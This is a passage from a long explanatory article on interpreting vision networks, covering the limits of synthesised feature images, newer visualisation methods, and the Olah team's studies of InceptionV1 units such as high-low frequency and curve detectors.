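In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen synthesised images did well above chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the worst case. People's habits of interpretation may suit the units that training tends to produce, even though those habits would fail on other units with the same extremes. A person can't tell from the two images which kind of unit they are looking at. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces the misleading kind, but they note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

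They also tested a prediction suggested by the theory, that people should find more linear units easier to interpret. For 84 InceptionV1 units, they started the search from each of the 20 photographs that excited the unit most and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. A linear unit's gradient doesn't turn at all. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps had higher scores in the earlier human tests (the rank correlation between turning and score was −0.36), but including all 512 steps weakened the correlation. A second measure of linearity, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the measure.

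The theorem covers inference from the extremes alone, and few researchers rely only on those. In the two-pixel example, a single test with the image (1, 0) distinguishes the units, as does inspecting their weights. Dataset examples add less information if they all come from the top of the activation range. Two units can share the ten photographs that activate them most and still differ on the rest, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their theorems extend to this case. Photographs from the middle of the range, test patterns and weights supply the missing information, and researchers have combined such evidence, particularly for curve detectors.

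Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, but not to confirm what a unit does. If a unit's synthesised image looks like fur, that is a good reason to test whether the unit responds to fur, but the test is still necessary. They also showed that anyone who can alter a network can make its synthesised images misleading, so outside auditors should not rely on them.

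### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work still uses synthesised images for hidden units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) makes them with MACO, on the grounds that MACO keeps each image within the distribution of natural images. This overstates what MACO does, because the method fixes only the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image. Olshausen and Field's cloudy textures match photographs in those strengths but have no edges.

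Görgün and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They synthesised images for the output classes of ResNet-50 and classified them with the same network. It gave the intended label to 21% of the images made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier parameterisation, 29% of those made with MACO, and 99.9% of those made with VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method. For one MACO image of a Maltese dog, the top label was "silky terrier" and the second was "coral reef". An image can evidently score high for its intended class and still score higher for others. Many of the Fourier and MACO images therefore fail to get the intended label even at the output, where InceptionV1 processed synthesised images and photographs most similarly.

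VITAL adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for photographs. This addresses the difference Geirhos and colleagues found, so VITAL's images should do better on their check. They might still fall short of a perfect score, because VITAL matches how often each activation value occurs in a unit's map but not where it occurs. A good score would also be weaker evidence than it would be for a method that doesn't aim at photographic activations. CLIP, a separate network, provides a test that VITAL doesn't optimise for. It recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, 13% of MACO's, and 69% of real photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly.

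The gain is less clear for hidden units, where participants in the user studies had little confidence in some of VITAL's images. For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues also compared the activations from synthesised images with those from the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. The synthesised image produced the higher activation in 31% of these pairs for the Fourier method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. With these settings, the Fourier method and MACO, which are designed to maximise activation, usually fell short of the best photographs. In the same type of network, however, Geirhos and colleagues found that synthesised images usually produced much larger activations than photographs. The theorem assumes that the search finds the true maximum, but in practice it may not.

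*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives up the search for an extreme. It asks how the whole distribution of natural images would change if one required a higher average activation and otherwise changed as little as possible. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) the activation it causes, the answer is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the requirement and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. Strong responses become much more common, but weaker ones stay in the sample. Selecting only images above a threshold works differently. A threshold of 2 leaves just the last group, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves a sample in which nine images out of ten come from the middle group, so the apparent meaning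 of a unit can change with the threshold.

This approach also avoids the theorem, at least in principle. Rearranging the formula gives

s(x) = (log q(x) − log p(x) + log Z) / β

so someone who knew both distributions completely would know the unit's response to every natural image, up to a constant. A viewer sees only a handful of samples, however. The method, EnergyDPS, draws them with a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs, which may add details of its own.

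*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (October 2026) found separate routes in image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for comparison with other images. The researchers started from a white canvas and changed a sparse set of pixels until the encoder's output closely matched its output for a target. People see nothing resembling the target in the result. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the match often dropped sharply before recovering. They conclude that the encoder can reach the same output from two quite different kinds of input. Because they blended the images' pixels, the test doesn't show in which layers the two routes separate. The study also compared whole outputs, not single units.

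## A survey of the first five layers of InceptionV1: from edges to brightness gradients to object boundaries

A synthesised image can suggest what a unit does but can't confirm it, so describing a whole layer requires other evidence too. In a 2020 survey in the online journal Distill, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families that seem to detect similar things. They considered each unit's synthesised images and dataset examples, the weights that connect it to the layer below, and how the next layer uses its output.

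| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabor units, colour contrast, coarser patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, small curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, brightness gradients, black-and-white, high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, spirals, fur, brightness gradients, eyes, very small heads |

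Olah's team sorted the units into families by hand. They suspect that some families are real groupings, but they describe many others as categories of convenience or have little confidence in them. They devoted whole articles to a few units and only a few minutes to many others. Throughout the survey, they use a synthesised image to refer to each unit, as a programmer uses a variable name. The image is easier to remember than "mixed3a 136", and the team doesn't claim that it captures everything the unit does. But a reader who sees a picture of fur instead of a number will probably think of the unit as a fur detector, whether or not anyone has tested that.

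In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his own team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some of the remaining units respond to too many things to fit any family. Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find features in the first five layers that a unit-by-unit survey misses.

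### Edges with either side dark

Most first-layer units in InceptionV1 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, as in other networks, but InceptionV1's are messier. Olah's team suspects that training adjusted the early layers poorly, because InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, with one the negative of the other.

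The second layer's filters measure one by one, so a unit there has a single weight for each first-layer unit and can't compare different positions. Even so, its "complex Gabor" units detect an edge at a given orientation largely regardless of which side is dark. They do this by giving positive weights to both filters of a pair. Take the filter [−1, 0, 1] from the first section and its negative, [1, 0, −1]:

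| Pixels | The two sums | After the rectifier | Added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 90 (dark to light) | 80, −80 | 80, 0 | 80 |
| 90, 10, 10 (light to dark) | −80, 80 | 0, 80 | 80 |
| 50, 50, 50 (no edge) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Without the rectifier, the two sums would cancel and the unit would output 0 for every patch.

Complex Gabor units also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position. When a striped pattern slides sideways under a single Gabor filter with stripes of the same width, the filter's response varies as cos φ, where φ is the offset and 360° is one full repeat of the stripes.

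| Offset of the stripes | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The filter and its negative | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The same, plus a pair shifted by 90° | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The negative filter covers offsets that the original misses, and another pair covers the rest. InceptionV1's complex Gabor units also combine several Gabor filters of similar orientation, although their weights are less tidy than in this example. They resemble the "complex cells" that Hubel and Wiesel described in the visual cortex, which respond to stripes at one orientation anywhere in the receptive field.

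Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call this pattern "unioning over cases", in which the network detects each case separately and then combines them. The evidence is unusually direct because a complex Gabor unit has a short list of weights, which apply to filters that can be displayed as pictures. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, used an automatic method to search for the image properties that account for much of the variation in a group of units' activations. They report that it found the correct properties for an artificial set of Gabor filters and for the first two layers of InceptionV1.

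### Lines, corners and the absence of colour

The third layer's filters measure three by three, so its units can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About 25% of the units are line detectors, which respond more to a single long line than to a Gabor pattern. Others detect tiny curves or corners, and one detects a very small circle. A curve unit adds up the responses of edge detectors whose orientation changes slightly from one position to the next.

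These units still respond moderately when only part of their shape is present. If a curve unit adds three edge responses of up to 30 each, a straight edge that matches only the middle segment produces 30 out of a possible 90. A small-curve unit will therefore also respond to many straight edges, and the name "curve" describes only the shape it responds to most strongly.

The fourth layer, mixed3a, has units that detect the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights of the black-and-white detector that the survey examines are negative and come from colour-detecting units. In a simplified form, its activation is

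max(0, b − c₁ − c₂ − …)

where b is a positive bias and each c is the activation of a colour unit. With b = 50, a colourless patch gives 50, and a patch that excites any colour unit to 50 or more gives 0. Olah's team points out that such a unit could help the network detect greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

The same layer has units whose synthesised images show triangles. But the next layer often seems to use them as detectors of several edges at once, or combines them with many other units to detect convex outlines. The image that most excites a unit can therefore be a poor guide to how the network uses that unit.

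### Brightness gradients

The survey lists brightness-gradient units in both mixed3a and mixed3b. These units respond to a patch that changes gradually from dark to light. Olah's team does not work through their circuits in the survey, so the label depends on its own inspection.

The label also implies that a unit responds to a slope alone, which is a stronger claim than it may seem. In the first section, [−1, 0, 1] responded to an edge as well as to a slope, and no bias could make it respond only to the slope. A later layer can do this by subtracting the response of a filter that detects abrupt changes, such as [1, −2, 1], which gives 0 on any steady slope. The table sums the responses across each row taken from the first section, counting both [1, −2, 1] and its negative after a rectifier.

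| Row of pixels | Sum for [−1, 0, 1] | Sum for [1, −2, 1] and its negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 (an edge) | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 (a gentle slope) | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10, 50, 90, 130, 170, 210 (a steep slope) | 320 | 0 | 320 |

A network could therefore easily learn to detect slopes but not edges. The best evidence that one does comes from AlexNet. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, drew 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations and blurred each to seven degrees, giving 2,534 test patterns. Blurring turns a sharp outline into a gradual slope. Only 7 of the 256 units in AlexNet's second layer had an average response at some intermediate blur that was higher than their strongest response to any sharp or maximally blurred shape.

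One of them, unit 77, often responded most strongly to gradual shading. The ten image patches that excited it most, out of about 36 million, included the rounded surfaces of a vacuum cleaner and a projector. Other patches changed from light at the top to dark at the bottom. Entezari and Bair found similar units in other layers, including one in the fifth layer that responds to rounded forms and, they think, builds on gradient detection.

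The blur test rules out that unit 77 is an ordinary edge detector that also responds to slopes, but the unit may not detect slopes in particular. Five of the seven units that passed simply responded to blurry regions. Its ten best patches and projections made with Zeiler and Fergus's method distinguish unit 77 from those five, but that method can reproduce a photograph's details even in an untrained network. A stronger test would compare the unit's responses to plain brightness ramps of varying steepness and direction with its responses to sharp edges of the same contrast. Entezari and Bair don't establish how the weights produce the unit's responses, so the subtraction in the table is only one possibility.

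### A detector nobody expected

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to a patch with fine detail on one side and only coarse detail on the other. Olah's team calls them high-low frequency detectors, because spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is. The team had not expected to find them, though it could easily have guessed that a vision network would have curve detectors.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines these units in much more detail than the survey does. The synthesised images always show fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, even with the diversity term on. Many of the dataset examples show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the lattice of a microphone. But the units also respond to the border between brushed metal and a shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so they detect the change in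 texture whether or not an object ends there.

The researchers also made test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the whole image and varied the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle.

The network could produce such a response in at least two ways. The layer below might have detectors for texture boundaries at particular orientations. Or it might have detectors for fine and coarse texture that respond regardless of orientation, which the high-low unit combines side by side. The weights support the second explanation. For unit 110, most of the strong weights from conv2d2 belong to one of two groups. One group excites the unit on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low detectors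 use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements.

Let F be the response to fine texture and C the response to coarse texture. A simplified detector for "coarse left, fine right" computes

max(0, F_right − F_left + C_left − C_right)

| Patch | F left, right | C left, right | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse left, fine right | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 10 |
| Fine left, coarse right | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0 |
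| Fine throughout | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Coarse throughout | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0 |

To check the two groups, the researchers approximated the weight from conv2d2 unit i to detector d at position (x, y) as

W_d(i, x, y) ≈ fᵢ A_d(x, y) + cᵢ B_d(x, y)

The non-negative numbers fᵢ and cᵢ measure how strongly unit i belongs to each group, and they are the same for all detectors. Each detector has its own maps of positive and negative weights, A_d and B_d. This calculation, called non-negative matrix factorisation, recovered two groups with nearly opposite maps, so where one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

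Asking for two groups always produces two groups, so the researchers also had to show that the groups were meaningful. They tested them with single-frequency patterns and found that one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. They also examined an apparent exception, conv2d2 unit 181, which already detects a contrast between textures. If the high-low detector used the unit to detect that contrast, the weights connecting the two should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they follow the pattern of the high-frequency group.

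This analysis simplifies the network. InceptionV1 combines all the conv2d2 maps into a few intermediate maps before computing mixed3a. The researchers multiplied the weights into and out of these intermediate maps together and ignored the rectifier between them. The small number of intermediate maps could also explain why only two groups emerge so clearly. But similar groups appeared in AlexNet and two other networks, some of which lack this bottleneck. The researchers also found high-low detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

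Entezari and Bair had described such units in AlexNet in December 2019, a few months before *Zoom In* appeared. They looked at all 256 units in the second layer and judged that 36 (14%) mainly detect a boundary between a blurred and a sharp region. For one of these units, the image patches that suppressed it most had the sharp and blurred sides swapped, as expected if the unit has opposing weights like those in InceptionV1. The count is subjective, but they were studying blur in the monkey brain, not trying to confirm the findings of Olah's team.

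Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that finding a feature in brains that artificial networks had predicted would be extremely strong evidence for universal features. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found something similar in mice. They recorded how cells in the visual cortex responded to 5,100 photographs and trained convolutional networks to predict those responses. They then used the networks to synthesise 20 very different images for each cell that should all excite it strongly.

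For many cells, one part of the receptive field responded to a fine texture even when the texture shifted, and the other part responded only to a fixed pattern of lower frequency. When the researchers showed the images to the mice, the cells responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image, compared with the 85% that the model predicted. That average comes from 500 cells in eight mice, and the researchers had picked the cells for the variety of their images. The match with InceptionV1 is partial, because its coarse-texture group does not require a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues also suggest that the cells help separate objects from their backgrounds.

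### Object boundaries

The high-low detectors contribute most to boundary detectors in the next layer, mixed3b. The boundary detectors' weights show that they combine several cues, although their synthesised images and dataset examples make them look like ordinary edge or curve detectors. For example, edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and vertical changes in frequency all excite unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries. If a grey bird is in front of a blurred grey wall, the unit can respond to the change from feathers to blur even if the edge is faint and there is no colour contrast.

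Unit 345 responds about equally whichever side has the finer texture, because it has similar positive weights for high-low detectors of both kinds, just as a complex Gabor unit has for a filter and its negative. Other boundary detectors also have negative weights for changes in frequency at certain angles, so a break in the texture where the object should continue reduces their response.

Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest weights from high-low detectors, eight detect boundaries of some sort. The survey suggests that boundary detection may be the "goal" of the high-low detectors, because gradient descent creates features only if later layers can use them. That argument needs some caution, because Chowers and Weiss found that a first layer acquires almost the same energy profile when the labels are random. The weights show that boundary units use the high-low detectors. Measuring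 how well the boundary units separate object boundaries from other edges would require comparing their responses with object outlines that people have marked in photographs.

### Labels from a program

*Network Dissection* assigns labels automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several collections of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. They generated the colour labels automatically, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. For each unit, the program finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marks the area above the threshold. It then compares this area M with the area L that carries the label for a concept:

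IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either, with each count summed over all the relevant photographs. A unit that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label of the highest-scoring one.

The method is repeatable and allows comparisons between many networks. MIT News' *Peering into neural networks* reports, for example, that in a network trained to colour grey photographs, a large majority of units detected textures. But the program can assign only labels on its list. In mixed3b, Olah's team found a unit whose best automatic label is "cat", although it seems to detect whiskers that point left. This could happen if, for example, a cat covers 10,000 pixels and the unit marks 500 of them, all on the whiskers. The IoU for "cat" is then 500/10,000 = 0.05, which is enough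 for the label. The program could not have labelled the unit "left-pointing", because Bau and colleagues removed words such as "left" and "top" when they merged the labels.

The program's labels are least reliable in the early layers. Bau and colleagues tested labels for the units that people could interpret in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They asked people whether each label described the image patches that activated the unit most strongly. In the first layer, people accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of those written by other people. In the fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, lists results for one first layer in which only 13 of 96 units passed the threshold for a label. Several were labelled "veined" and one "sky". A first-layer filter covers far too small a patch for sky to be identified, so the "sky" unit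 probably responds to some simple property that skies often have.

Hand-sorting allows more precise descriptions, but another team might sort the same units differently. The whisker label is also only an interpretation and would need its own test, for example with drawn lines that point left or right.

Bau and colleagues also tested the survey's assumption that single units are worth describing. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation like the one that turned a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do, at least in that layer and for the concepts on the list.

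### Switching off a head detector

Strong weights show that the next layer uses a unit, but not that the network's final label depends on it. The team's evidence for that dependence comes from higher layers of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways over several layers. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end they excite units that respond to heads facing either way, which is again a union over cases.

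In his slides, Olah reports that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This kind of experiment is needed to test the claim, but the slides give the result in one line, without numbers. *Zoom In* promised a later article analysing the circuit in depth and testing it by editing the weights.

The result would be much stronger if measurements showed that the network still recognised animals that face left, and that removing a different unit did less harm. *Zoom In* also mentions more direct connections from parts of the head to the later head detectors, which bypass the left and right pathways. The size of the effect would show how much the network relies on them. Because the two pathways inhibit each other, removing the right-facing unit may also make left-facing units respond more strongly. Some of the errors could come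 from that rather than from the loss of the unit's own signal.

The team published a more detailed intervention on the survey's early layers in *Curve Circuits*, where they replaced the learned weights behind the curve detectors with handwritten ones.

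## Curve detectors: one kind of unit tested and traced back to the pixels

To replace a unit's weights with handwritten ones, people first need to know how the unit behaves. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and four colleagues at OpenAI determined how ten units in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, behave, and published their results in Distill in 2020. According to Olah and colleagues, each unit responds to curved lines and outlines at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The units respond a little more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

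Almost all researchers accept that first-layer units detect edges, but many doubt that later units detect ears or cars. Because of this disagreement, Cammarata's team chose to study curves, which are only a small step beyond edges. Curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can produce as many as they need. The units that detect them are close enough to the image that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

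### Four claims in one

The team suspected that people who argue about whether a unit "detects curves" often mean different things, so they separated four claims:

- Causality: the unit responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to occur with them.
- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii, colours, brightness levels and textures.
- Purity: it has no second, unrelated function.
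- Family: together, the units cover every orientation.

A unit could satisfy some of these and fail others. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379, which the team studied most closely, show clocks. If the unit detected clocks rather than curves, nearly all of its strongest responses would still be to images that contain a curve, but the causality claim would be false.

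### Photographs from the whole range of activations

The team first synthesised images to excite the units. The images always showed curves, even with the diversity term. This is evidence that curves cause the units to fire and that no other kind of stimulus excites them as strongly. But as the team points out, it can't rule out a second kind that excites them only weakly.

The synthesised curves also have short lines at right angles to them, like the teeth of a comb, so the stimulus that activates these units most is slightly more specific than a plain curve. The team doesn't know why the lines appear. They might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, help later units detect fur, or be a by-product of how the network builds its line detectors.

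The team sampled photographs from the whole range of unit 379's activations to study its weaker responses. They used the sum before the rectifier because it also shows how far an image is from activating the unit.

| Sum before the rectifier | What the images typically show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves at the unit's preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
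| Near zero | straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45° off |

This ordering is better evidence than the top photographs alone. We wouldn't expect a clock detector to give its lowest values to curves facing the wrong way. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who had seen the photographs that activated a unit most could predict little about its weaker responses. Unit 379's weaker responses, however, follow the same pattern as its strong ones.

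Someone who knows the activations may see curves where they expect them, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without knowing how strongly each activated the unit. The team had picked a fixed number of images at random from each successive range of activations. Cammarata sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45° from the unit's preferred orientation) and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well, and images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves.

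However, the unit also responded to many images that he had labelled as unrelated. To find out why, the team broke the sum into its parts. If hᵢ(x, y) is the activation of unit i in the layer below at position (x, y), Wᵢ(x, y) the weight on it and b the bias, then the sum before the rectifier is

b + Σᵢ Σₓ,ᵧ Wᵢ(x, y) · hᵢ(x, y)

Each product is one lower unit's contribution at one position. (The formula omits a rectifier in an intermediate step, as did the team's analysis of the high-low frequency detectors.) The team synthesised an image that excites the lower units in proportion to their contributions. Many of these images showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some of the faint curves were real. The team concludes that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person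 does.

That conclusion is partly circular. The contributions include the unit's own weights, which form a curve, so in a busy texture they will highlight any fragments that lie along a curve. A second person could check the conclusion independently by looking for curves in the original images without seeing the synthesised ones.

### Rare strong responses

Unit 379 is active in only about 11% of cases. Its average sum before the rectifier is about −200, and the frequency of positive values falls off exponentially, so most responses are weak. The strong responses, where the unit is highly selective, are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation occurs. Most images labelled as curves also produce a weak response or none. Taken at face value, that would mean the unit misses most curves.

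The team attributes this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. An invented example with 10,000 images shows how both could matter:

| Response | Images | Average activation | Total activation | Images with a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 300 |
| Medium | 90 | 300 | 27,000 | 81 |
| Strong | 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 10 |

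Among images that don't activate the unit, wrongly labeling 1% as curves would add 89 apparent misses, nearly as many as the 91 real curves with medium or strong responses. The team therefore did not report what share of curves the unit detects.

The team instead weighted each image by its activation, because a stronger activation has more effect on the next layer. In the example, only 36% of the images that activate the unit contain a curve, but those images supply 56% of its total activation. For the real unit, they found that curves and imperfect curves supply 55%.

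The other 45% comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The team thinks that these are mostly labelling errors or cases where noise in the image activates the unit. The faint curves give some support to the first explanation, but this evidence is weaker for the reason above. The data rule out a common second stimulus that excites the unit strongly, but a large part of the unit's output could still carry information about something other than curves, such as edges with roughly the right orientation.

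### Drawing the stimulus

The team also rotated photographs that excite one of the units and recorded how all ten responded. As the photograph turned, the first unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded more strongly. Plotted against the angle, each unit's response forms a smooth bump. The test shows that the units detect the same feature at different orientations, but it doesn't show that the feature is a curve. In a photograph of a clock, the rim, marks and hands all rotate together, so ten detectors of clock rims would give the same result.

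Drawn test patterns remove this ambiguity because they contain no clock face or fur that could explain the response. Visual neuroscientists often use such patterns, and had used similar drawings to find cells that detect curves. The experimenter chooses a few properties, such as orientation and radius, draws an image for every combination and plots the responses as a map. Photographs are not labelled with these properties and rarely contain clear curves.

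Simple drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The curves that produced the strongest activation had the same orientation as the synthesised image and a similar curvature. The units responded to a wide range of radii. They also responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, as expected, since a tighter curve of the same length turns through more directions. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. These results are the best evidence for generality, and they also support causality, because the drawings contain almost nothing but a curve.

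The units also respond partially to straight edges at certain orientations, so they might respond to any shape that points the right way. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The map of responses had two bands, one for each line, where that line ran along part of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, because there the whole angle most resembled the curve. The team then rounded the corner step by step, and the maximum response rose with each step, which shows that the units respond to angles but more strongly to curves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) similarly explains that corners may partly activate arc detectors because the two sides of a corner line up with the ends of an arc.

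The maps also contain streaks where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the activation by as much as several standard deviations. Cammarata's team calls the units fragile for this reason, and found the same problem in the Gabor units of the second layer, so the curve units may inherit it from that layer. The tests varied only two properties, and the team expects that changing pixels freely could reveal much worse cases. The generality claim therefore holds for broad trends but not for every drawing. An experimenter who draws only one curve for each condition could easily mistake one of these jumps for a real preference, so it would be safer to average over several slightly shifted copies.

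Test patterns can reveal only responses to shapes that someone thought of drawing, so they can't establish purity on their own. They can also push the unit's response to 24 standard deviations above the average, far outside its usual range. The labelled photographs cover the usual range, but with less control over what each image contains.

### Gaps between the ten units

The family claim holds less well than the other three. When the team plotted the responses of all ten units around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no unit responds strongly. Other units, which respond to curves at two different orientations, partly fill the gaps. Gorton later repeated the drawn-curve test on features found with a sparse autoencoder, and reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) that some of them respond at missing orientations.

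The test also revealed a difference between layers. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers respond to their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to the opposite one, 180° away. The team calls these weaker responses echoes. The units in mixed3b have none. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe orientation in a way that could account for both patterns. They searched InceptionV1's activations for groups of directions that work together, and found one group that responds to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through an angle θ, the group's activity is mostly a sum of waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. These account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. A unit can combine the first two in different proportions:

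| Combination | θ = 0° | θ = 90° | θ = 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ | 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 cos θ + 0.7 cos 2θ | 1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

After a rectifier, the first unit responds only to its preferred orientation, while the second also responds weakly away from its own. On this account, the ten units all measure one continuous quantity, and the gaps are orientations that no single unit measures well.

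### How the layer below produces the response

The tests so far examine only how the unit responds to its input. *Curve Circuits*, published in 2021, traces how earlier layers produce that response. Gabor filters in the first layer feed rough line detectors. These feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the curve units in mixed3b.

In the last step, the weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid. Olah and colleagues show that if the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later unit therefore responds to small pieces of curve arranged along a larger one. If the units respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

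A simplified unit that detects the top of a circle shows how this arrangement could produce the responses the team measured. The unit takes input from three positions along an arch. At the left, it adds 1 for a rising line (/) and subtracts 1 for a falling one (\\). In the middle, it adds 1 for a level line (–). At the right, it adds 1 for a falling line and subtracts 1 for a rising one. Its bias is −1.

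| Pattern | Left, middle, right | Sum with the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | /, –, \\ | 2 | 2 |
| Pointed roof | /, nothing, \\ | 1 | 1 |
| Level line through the middle | nothing, –, nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | \\, –, / | −2 | 0 |

As in the experiments, curves give the strongest response, angles a weaker one, straight lines a sum near zero, and opposing curves the lowest value. The partial response to angles follows from adding up pieces of a curve, so it doesn't require a second function. The team uses this argument to defend the purity claim.

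The same arrangement serves the other orientations. Turning the whole pattern of weights by a quarter turn gives a detector for the side of a circle. In general, let W_φ(α, p) be the weight that a curve unit with orientation φ gives to a lower unit with orientation α at position p. If R turns a position around the centre by an angle ρ, then

W_{φ+ρ}(α + ρ, Rp) ≈ W_φ(α, p)

The weight between two units stays about the same if both units and the offset between them are turned by the same angle. The team calls this equivariance. On a square grid it can be exact only for quarter turns, because other rotations move positions off the grid. Even approximate equivariance greatly reduces how much there is to explain. Ten early units and ten later ones have a hundred grids of weights between them, but if only the difference in orientation matters, there are only about ten kinds of grid. Since the layers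 below have similar symmetries, the reduction for the whole circuit is about fiftyfold.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* found a compatible pattern with a different method, which removes weights while trying to preserve a unit's response to chosen images. In unit conv4:53, different sets of weights handled arcs at different rotations, but a single set handled arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. One would expect this if the network builds a separate detector for each orientation and makes each one tolerant of size.

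### A handwritten version

If this account is correct, someone should be able to use it to write a curve detector without copying the learned weights. Olah and Cammarata did so for *Curve Circuits*. Olah calls the result a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does instead of from its code. A small Python program fills in the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights, which span hundreds of units in five layers, from edge filters to curve detectors.

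The team then gave both versions the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The earlier article by Olah and colleagues describes the imitation as significant but not exact. Drawn curves are the easiest test for the handwritten units, which were designed to detect such shapes. They tolerate colour and texture less well than the learned units do. The learned layers contain many units for texture and other surface properties, and Cammarata had studied how the shape detectors gradually take in more of their output. The handwritten circuit appears to capture the geometry of curve detection but not all of this processing of surface properties.

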